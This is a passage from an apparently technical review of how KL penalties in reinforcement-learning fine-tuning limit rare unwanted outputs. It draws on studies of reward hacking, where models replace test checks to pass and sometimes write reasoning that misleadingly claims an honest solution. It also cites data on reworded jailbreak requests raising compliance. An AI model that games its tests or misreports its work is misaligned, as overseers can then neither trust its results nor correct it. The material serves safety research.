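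One model had a p of 0.66, so its threshold was about 1.5. With a payoff ratio 25% above that threshold, it was 88% honest after 100 training steps. Another model, trained with a ratio 10% below its own threshold, was 49% honest after 100 steps and still becoming less honest. With a ratio 5% below the threshold, all four runs of that second model ended up honest. Runs just below the threshold could recover by getting better at the task. A checker that gives a reward of 1 for either route sets the ratio to 1, which is below the threshold for every model that sometimes fails.

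### Strategy collapse

Huang and colleagues group responses into strategies by how training affects them. Two responses belong to the same strategy if a training update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates from other responses affect both in nearly the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched the solution methods a person would recognise.

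The result for the KL penalty, introduced earlier for a single choice, treats each strategy as an action with a fixed reward. If the best strategy has a reference probability of 0.1%, it gets at least 99% of the probability once its reward exceeds every other strategy's by 11.5 times β. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.0115 is enough, so a cheating strategy that always passes would reach that share on any problem where honest attempts pass less than about 98.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues derive the fixed rewards only for an early stage of training, when the number of updates is much smaller than the number of tokens in a response.

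They prove similar results for two other penalties, which some researchers use to preserve variety. One is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and the other is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both policies with their average. The table shows a reward gap large enough for the best strategy to receive at least half the probability.

| Penalty | Reference probability of one in 1,000 | Reference probability of one in a million |
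|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference | 6.9β | 13.8β |
| KL in the opposite direction | 2β | 2β |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.4β | 1.4β |

Making cheating rarer in the reference does not raise these limits under the alternative penalties. A designer who switched to one of those penalties to keep a variety of honest answers would lose most of the protection against a rare, unwanted strategy.

Huang and colleagues also argue that common training methods drive a model towards a single strategy even without a penalty, and that accuracy eventually collapses because the model needs several. In their experiments, accuracy often rose and then fell abruptly, including in runs with KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. But their explanation has a gap, because their lower bound on the number of strategies counts them across all the test questions. For 500 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the bound is at most about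 290 strategies, so a model with just one strategy for each question, or 500 in total, would satisfy it.

In their alternative, Mesh Learning, another language model suggests four methods for each problem before training, and the model being trained then attempts the problem with each one. A penalty discourages any method from gaining probability faster than the others. For each method, the penalty uses the average log-probability of the correct responses minus their average log-probability under the reference. The penalty is zero when this difference is equal for all the methods.

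On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO, a standard method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made no difference, and neither did adding the suggested methods without the balancing penalty.

Huang and colleagues did not test Mesh Learning on cheating. If cheating were one of the listed methods, the balancing penalty would counter its advantage as a strategy by pushing its odds relative to the honest methods back towards their reference values. But the penalty can include a method only if some of its responses pass, so it would not help on problems where every honest attempt fails.

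### How rare cheating grows

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured cheating in a number game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The training reward depended mainly on whether the test passed, while the researchers separately checked whether the answer was right.

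Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat. The researchers took models that had not learned to cheat and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only responses that passed the test, as is common practice. This filtering is a form of conditioning on success. About 1.2% of the remaining examples were still cheats, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution.

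After imitation, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed near zero. In the final test, with responses sampled normally, Qwen2.5-7B cheated 85% of the time, nearly always by replacing the test's check.

Conditioning on success is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The starting model would have to cheat on a typical problem almost six times as often as it found an honest solution, but cheating was rare at the start. Khalifa and colleagues also report that some models gave up correct solutions and cheated instead, which is closer to what the strategy-only formula predicts.

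They also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000, using 5%, 10% and 20%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time with all three shares, and a higher share only made it reach that level sooner. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final level, which was about 19% with the 5% share and 45–52% with the other two.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems, using two Qwen models and two loopholes. It measures the *onset* of cheating, the first training step at which at least half the responses cheated. How often a model cheated at the start did not determine the onset. Some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach it, and the same starting model could reach it at very different times under different training settings.

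Cheating began earlier when the model wrote more responses per problem. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra responses give the model more chances to discover a rare cheat during training. If a model cheats once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 responses contains a cheat 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time.

Their runs used GRPO, which also amplifies rare successes. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0, a passing response scores 1 if half the group passes. If a single cheat is the only response out of 16 to pass, it scores 3.9. Training therefore reinforces the first cheat more strongly the less often honest attempts succeed.

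Putting easy problems first also made the onset of cheating earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems then come later, when the model has already discovered how to cheat and honest successes offer little competition. They built a simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose four other orderings. In real training, these delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

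Cheating does not always spread this easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, and Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, several open models learned to cheat consistently. With a KL penalty, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem.

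## Harmful outputs of language models during fine-tuning

A model can give dangerous instructions in many different wordings, and a designer wants to avoid all of them. The disfavoured action is therefore a class of responses, and ε is the total probability that the reference policy assigns to that class. This total is much harder to know than the probability of a single response.

### From tokens to a class of responses

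Any single long response is improbable, whether or not it is harmful, but a class of similar responses may be much more probable. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 places where any of five phrases would work. It then has about 95 trillion versions. If each version has a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> under the reference policy, their total probability is about 1%.

Small risks at each token also add up. If the text so far is harmless and each new token has a probability h of making it harmful, a response of T tokens becomes harmful with probability

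$$\varepsilon=1-(1-h)^T\approx Th.$$

If h is one in 100,000, this probability is 0.2% for 200 tokens and 2% for 2,000. To keep the probability at one in a million for a 200-token response, h would have to be five in a billion.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. If so, nearly all of the KL penalty for a harmful answer comes from those tokens, as with the harmful plan described earlier, and making the answer longer adds little to the penalty.

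### Training against rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model writes one. As the model improves, it writes fewer of them, and training has less to correct. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, try to solve this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad responses. Each training step works as follows:

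1. The second model writes several responses to a prompt. It usually starts as a copy of the main model.
2. The algorithm weights these responses to imitate samples from a target distribution proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-k\,r(y)}$, where π is the main model's current policy, r is the reward and k is a positive number. This target favours responses that score badly but that the main model might still write.
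3. An update moves the second model closer to the target. It uses the direction of KL divergence that penalises missing any part of the target, so that the second model learns many kinds of bad response.
4. The main model writes its own responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely.
5. A further term lowers the main model's probability of the bad responses from step 2.

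The target uses the formula for the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed. If a slur reply has a probability of one in a million and scores 1 below the plain reply, the slur reply makes up 99.8% of the target when k = 20. The researchers generally got their best results with k between 5 and 30.

RePULSe was first tested on DistilGPT2, a small model that had to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. An output was bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. The two-token limit made it possible to calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly, but this still meant checking about 50,000 possible first tokens. Ordinary training quickly lowered this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe lowered it much more, with nearly the same average reward.

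In this experiment, the model was trained without a KL penalty and wrote completions such as "member member". With a heavy penalty (β = 10), it wrote "world leader" and "college professor". The penalty kept the text fluent and varied, which is the usual reason for including it.

Zhao and colleagues then used two larger models and 20,000 training prompts, some designed to elicit harmful answers. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they chose by reading examples.

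| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad if the reward is below | −5 | −7 |
| Penalty weight β | 0.2 | 2 |

Bad outputs were rare in both settings. As a second measure, the researchers averaged the rewards of the worst 0.01% of responses in the first setting and the worst 0.3% in the second. They chose these shares so that the responses would be about as bad as those below the threshold.

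RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so the other methods got twice as many updates. Even so, at low rates of bad output, RePULSe had a better tradeoff between that rate and the average *return*, the reward minus the KL penalty. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading string to the prompt. The attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad, so a model that gives a bad response once in 1,000 responses would fail 63% of the time.

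Ordinary training can miss a rare output because it draws too few samples. In the first setting, the ordinary methods drew about 400,000 responses during all of training. A bad response whose probability stayed at one in a million would have had a 67% chance of never appearing.

### What the penalty costs in bad outputs

Even perfect training with a KL penalty leaves some bad outputs if the reference policy produces them. Zhao and colleagues sketch an argument that removing them must lower the return. The policy with the highest return gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, including bad ones. Any policy less likely to produce bad outputs is a different policy, so its return must be lower.

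Under the optimal policy, a response that scores 5 below the soft value keeps a fraction $e^{-5/\beta}$ of its reference probability. That is about one in 70 billion at β = 0.2, but 8% at β = 2. Nearly all the bad outputs of this kind that remain under the lighter penalty (β = 0.2) are therefore due to incomplete training, whereas the objective itself preserves a noticeable share under the heavier one.

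The unavoidable loss of return can be very small. Let b be the probability of a bad output under the optimal policy. The best policy with no bad outputs is the optimal policy restricted to the other responses, and its return is lower by

$$\beta\ln\frac{1}{1-b}\approx\beta b.$$

With β = 2 and b = 0.3%, the loss is 0.006 on a reward scale from about −10 to 10. A much larger loss would therefore come from imperfect training rather than from the trade-off. Zhao and colleagues found that suppressing bad outputs too strongly reduced the average return considerably.

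RePULSe outperformed ordinary methods only when training ran long enough. With weaker KL penalties, the models took longer to converge, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did better. RePULSe trains a second model to produce harmful outputs. If the main model is large and rarely misbehaves, the second model may have too few bad examples to learn from. A capable second model would also be dangerous if it leaked.

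### A penalty measured on the wrong prompts

The KL penalty compares the learned policy with the reference policy only on training prompts. If every training prompt includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests, the learned policy could have zero divergence from the reference on those prompts and still comply with every harmful request when the instruction is missing.

Latif and colleagues found this gap when studying VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning. They tried to make it safer in three ways. In each case, they used a system prompt during training to tell the model to refuse harmful requests, and another language model graded its answers and visible reasoning. They rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

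One version used GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) for diverging from the original model. The other two used *evolution strategies*, which make slightly altered copies of a model, score them, and move the model's parameters towards the better copies. One of the two, ESPG, also pulled the parameters back towards their starting values.

The researchers then removed the system prompt, gave each model 200 harmful requests, and collected eight responses to each. The table includes Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker-3B was made from.

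| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5% | – |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |

GRPO reached the highest reward during training but did not clearly change safety in plain chat (−0.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 1.6). The plain-chat test used different prompts and sampling settings from the checks with the system prompt, so the study does not isolate the effect of removing that prompt. Each method had only one training run, and GRPO used 1,000 training prompts while the others used 30.

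Regardless of these results, if the average divergence per response is K nats on some set of prompts, the unsafe rate on those prompts can differ from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. Latif and colleagues point out that a value of K measured with the system prompt does not limit this difference when the system prompt is absent.

Their logged divergence is also less reassuring than it looks. It stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but the responses averaged roughly 770 tokens, so the divergence could be up to about 1.5 nats per response. Even for prompts with the safety instruction, that would only limit the change in the unsafe rate to about 86 percentage points.

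ESPG's pull on the parameters does not depend on the choice of prompts. ESPG produced 3.8 percentage points fewer unsafe responses than evolution strategies without the pull, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.1. But limiting the parameters does not guarantee a limit on unsafe responses either, unless we know how sharply behaviour can change as the parameters move, which nobody measured.

### One model, many reference probabilities

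The same study shows how much ε can vary for a single reference model. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Turning reasoning on in the 1.7-billion-parameter version raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 31.7% to 40.8%, with no change to its parameters.

Rewording harmful requests had a larger effect. The rewrites used 20 styles, including persuasive arguments, translations and ciphers. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those rewritten in the style that was most effective against it. For VibeThinker-3B, the figures were 38.5% and 58.8%, according to a different judge from the one used for the previous table.

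The training stage that supplies the reference also matters. On one set of harmful requests, the base version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time. The version trained to follow instructions gave them 4.8% of the time after supervised training and 9.8% after the later stages, which ended with reinforcement learning. If the base model were the reference, ε would be about one in three on these requests. A policy that always answered unsafely would then need a divergence of only about 1 nat from the reference, compared with 13.8 nats if unsafe answers had a probability of one in a million.

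### A reference that keeps moving

As noted earlier, resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the penalty: n ideal updates have the same optimum as a single one with β/n. With a constant reward gap Δ, the odds of the disfavoured action after n updates are therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{n\Delta/\beta}.$$

Take β = 1, Δ = 0.5 and ε of one in a million, and suppose that each update reaches its optimum.

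| Updates | Fixed reference | Reference reset after every update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00016% | 0.00016% |
| 10 | 0.00016% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 0.00016% | 2.2% |
| 28 | 0.00016% | 55% |
| 40 | 0.00016% | 99.8% |

In the last column, each update produces a policy that diverges from the previous one by at most 0.031 nats, but after 28 updates the policy has diverged from the original reference by 6.9 nats. A developer who looked only at the penalty for each update would see nothing unusual.

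Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (September 2026, revised October) describes KLPO, a method that deliberately uses a moving reference. It addresses a problem in training agents. An episode can take minutes, so many computers generate episodes with slightly old copies of the model while another computer updates it. KLPO penalises divergence from the copy that generated each episode and needs no separate reference model.

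For each copy μ and signal f, such as a reward, the ideal updated policy satisfies

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}=f(a)-c,$$

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. KLPO adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. This avoids the usual correction for old data, which multiplies updates by probability ratios that can become extreme.

The equation is the usual optimal policy with μ as the reference. The gains in log-odds add up as newer copies replace older ones, but more slowly when episodes come from older copies. If each episode comes from a copy three updates old, the example above takes about four times as many updates to pass one half. Real updates also move only part of the way to their targets, which also slows the process. These delays do not restore the protection of the original ε, so a designer who wants that protection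 would need a second penalty for moving away from a fixed model.

### How software can weaken the penalty

Even with a fixed reference, the code may not apply the penalty in the formula. Training software estimates the divergence from the responses that the model writes. Let δ be the reference probability of a response, or a token, divided by its current probability. Three common estimates are

$$k_1=-\ln\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\ln\delta.$$

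The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ both give the correct KL divergence when averaged over the model's own samples, and $k_3$ often varies less from sample to sample. But training depends on the penalty's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the divergence is accurate.

The software can either subtract an estimate from the reward or add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it directly. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting forces on a response's log-probability. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the correct force, ln(1/δ). Adding $k_1$ to the loss gives a force that averages to zero and does not depend on the reference. Adding $k_3$ to the loss, as GRPO does, gives a force of 1 − δ.

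For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the last of these stops growing almost immediately.

| Current probability | Correct force | Force from $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 1.00 |

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that $k_3$ in the loss instead penalises, at each token, the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained policy. Under that penalty, a one-in-a-million reply needs a reward gap of only about 2β, instead of 13.8β, to become the more likely one (see the earlier comparison of penalties).

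Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives a reply containing a slur a probability ε of one in a million. If the reply's reward is 0.5 higher than the plain reply's, the correct penalty keeps its probability at 0.015%, but with $k_3$ in the loss the optimum is 80%. If its reward is 1 lower, the correct penalty lets its probability fall to about 1/22,000 of ε. With $k_3$ in the loss, it falls only to 1/11 of ε, because that loss heavily penalizes making any reply much rarer than it is in the reference. Using $k_3$ in the loss is therefore worse both at stopping a harmful reply that the reward overrates and at letting training remove one that the reward correctly scores low.

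Liu and colleagues prove that adding $k_2$ to the loss gives the correct gradient, as long as the model trains on its own fresh samples. Their proof treats the whole response as one action. Applying $k_2$ to each token separately leaves out the effect of early tokens on later penalties.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with β = 0.5, training with $k_1$ in the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty. The model stayed closer to the reference with $k_2$ in the loss than with $k_3$.

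*A Comedy of Estimators* reports tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also trained on mathematics. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gave stable training and the best results of the four combinations. Adding $k_1$ to the loss made training unstable in several runs, probably because it adds random noise. Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward made training collapse, while adding it to the loss kept training stable but gave lower scores. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored about 19% higher, in relative terms, on science questions outside its training subject. Neither paper measured harmful outputs, so the consequences for rare disfavoured replies are derived mathematically, not from an experiment.

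GRPO's rescaling of rewards can also weaken the penalty. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.004.

### Which training recipes still use the penalty

Many recent recipes have no penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy. Lambert describes this change in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models. In the first work to apply RLHF to language models, researchers set a target divergence and adjusted the penalty coefficient β by up to 2% at each step to stay near it. Later recipes mostly used a small constant β, and many recipes for training on checkable answers then dropped the penalty.

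The table combines Lambert's account with remarks by Liu and colleagues and the method of Zhang.

| Recipe or software | Penalty towards a reference |
|---|---|
| GRPO, as used for DeepSeek-R1 | Kept, with $k_3$ in the loss |
| open-instruct, an open training library | Kept, with a constant β of 0.05 |
| ProRL, a recipe for long training runs | Kept, with $k_2$ in the loss and periodic resets of the reference |
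| KLPO | Replaced by a penalty towards the copy that generated the data |
| DAPO, a method for checkable answers | Dropped |
| GLM-5 | Dropped |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | Dropped, with no reference policy |
| TMax, a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal | Dropped after tests |

A library's setting is only a default. Lambert shows a training run with open-instruct that used β = 0.

Developers drop the penalty mainly because it slows learning. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". In the TMax tests, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Lambert says agent developers now worry more about the gap between the model being updated and the copy that generates its data. Several new methods therefore ignore updates from tokens on which the two disagree too much. Like KLPO, they limit the size of each step rather than the total distance from a trusted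 model.

Lambert also argues that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from text that the model already writes. He cites a study in which reinforcement learning found solutions closer to the original model than supervised training did. This tendency can preserve old skills, but it does not penalise a disfavoured response. When β is zero, a low starting probability can only delay such a response. The delay may last longer than the training run, as with the one-in-a-million output that 400,000 samples would probably miss. It may also end as soon as the model happens to produce the response and gets a high reward.

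### What a developer would have to check

Suppose a developer wants harmful responses to stay below one in 100,000 after training, whatever the reward model gets wrong. If rewards lie within a range R, the optimal policy can multiply the probability of the harmful class by at most $e^{R/\beta}$. The developer therefore needs

$$\varepsilon\,e^{R/\beta}\le 10^{-5}.$$

Here ε is the total probability that the reference policy assigns to the class of harmful outputs, including every wording and, for a reasoning model, harmful content in the visible reasoning. One can estimate ε by sampling from the reference policy. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below some value δ requires about 3/δ samples, all of them harmless.

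| Penalty weight β, with R = 1 | Largest acceptable ε | Harmless samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 in a million | 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 4.5 in 10 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 0.05 | 2 in 100 trillion | about 150 trillion |

At β = 0.05, the default in open-instruct, nobody could verify the condition by sampling. Harmful responses might still be rare because they receive low rewards, but the developer would then be relying on the reward rather than on the low reference probability. The calculation should also use the β that training applies after any rescaling of rewards.

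The samples have to cover the prompts that users will send. Two million harmless replies to ordinary questions would be little evidence of how the model answers a reworded harmful request, or how it behaves without its system prompt. On requests where the reference policy gives unsafe answers 15% of the time, it doesn't meet the low-probability condition even before training.

Finally, the developer has to confirm that the reference stays fixed and that the code pulls the model toward it with the correct strength. A useful test is to keep a copy of the original model and measure the finished model's total divergence from it per response, on prompts not used in training. An average over prompts can still hide a large divergence on a few of them.
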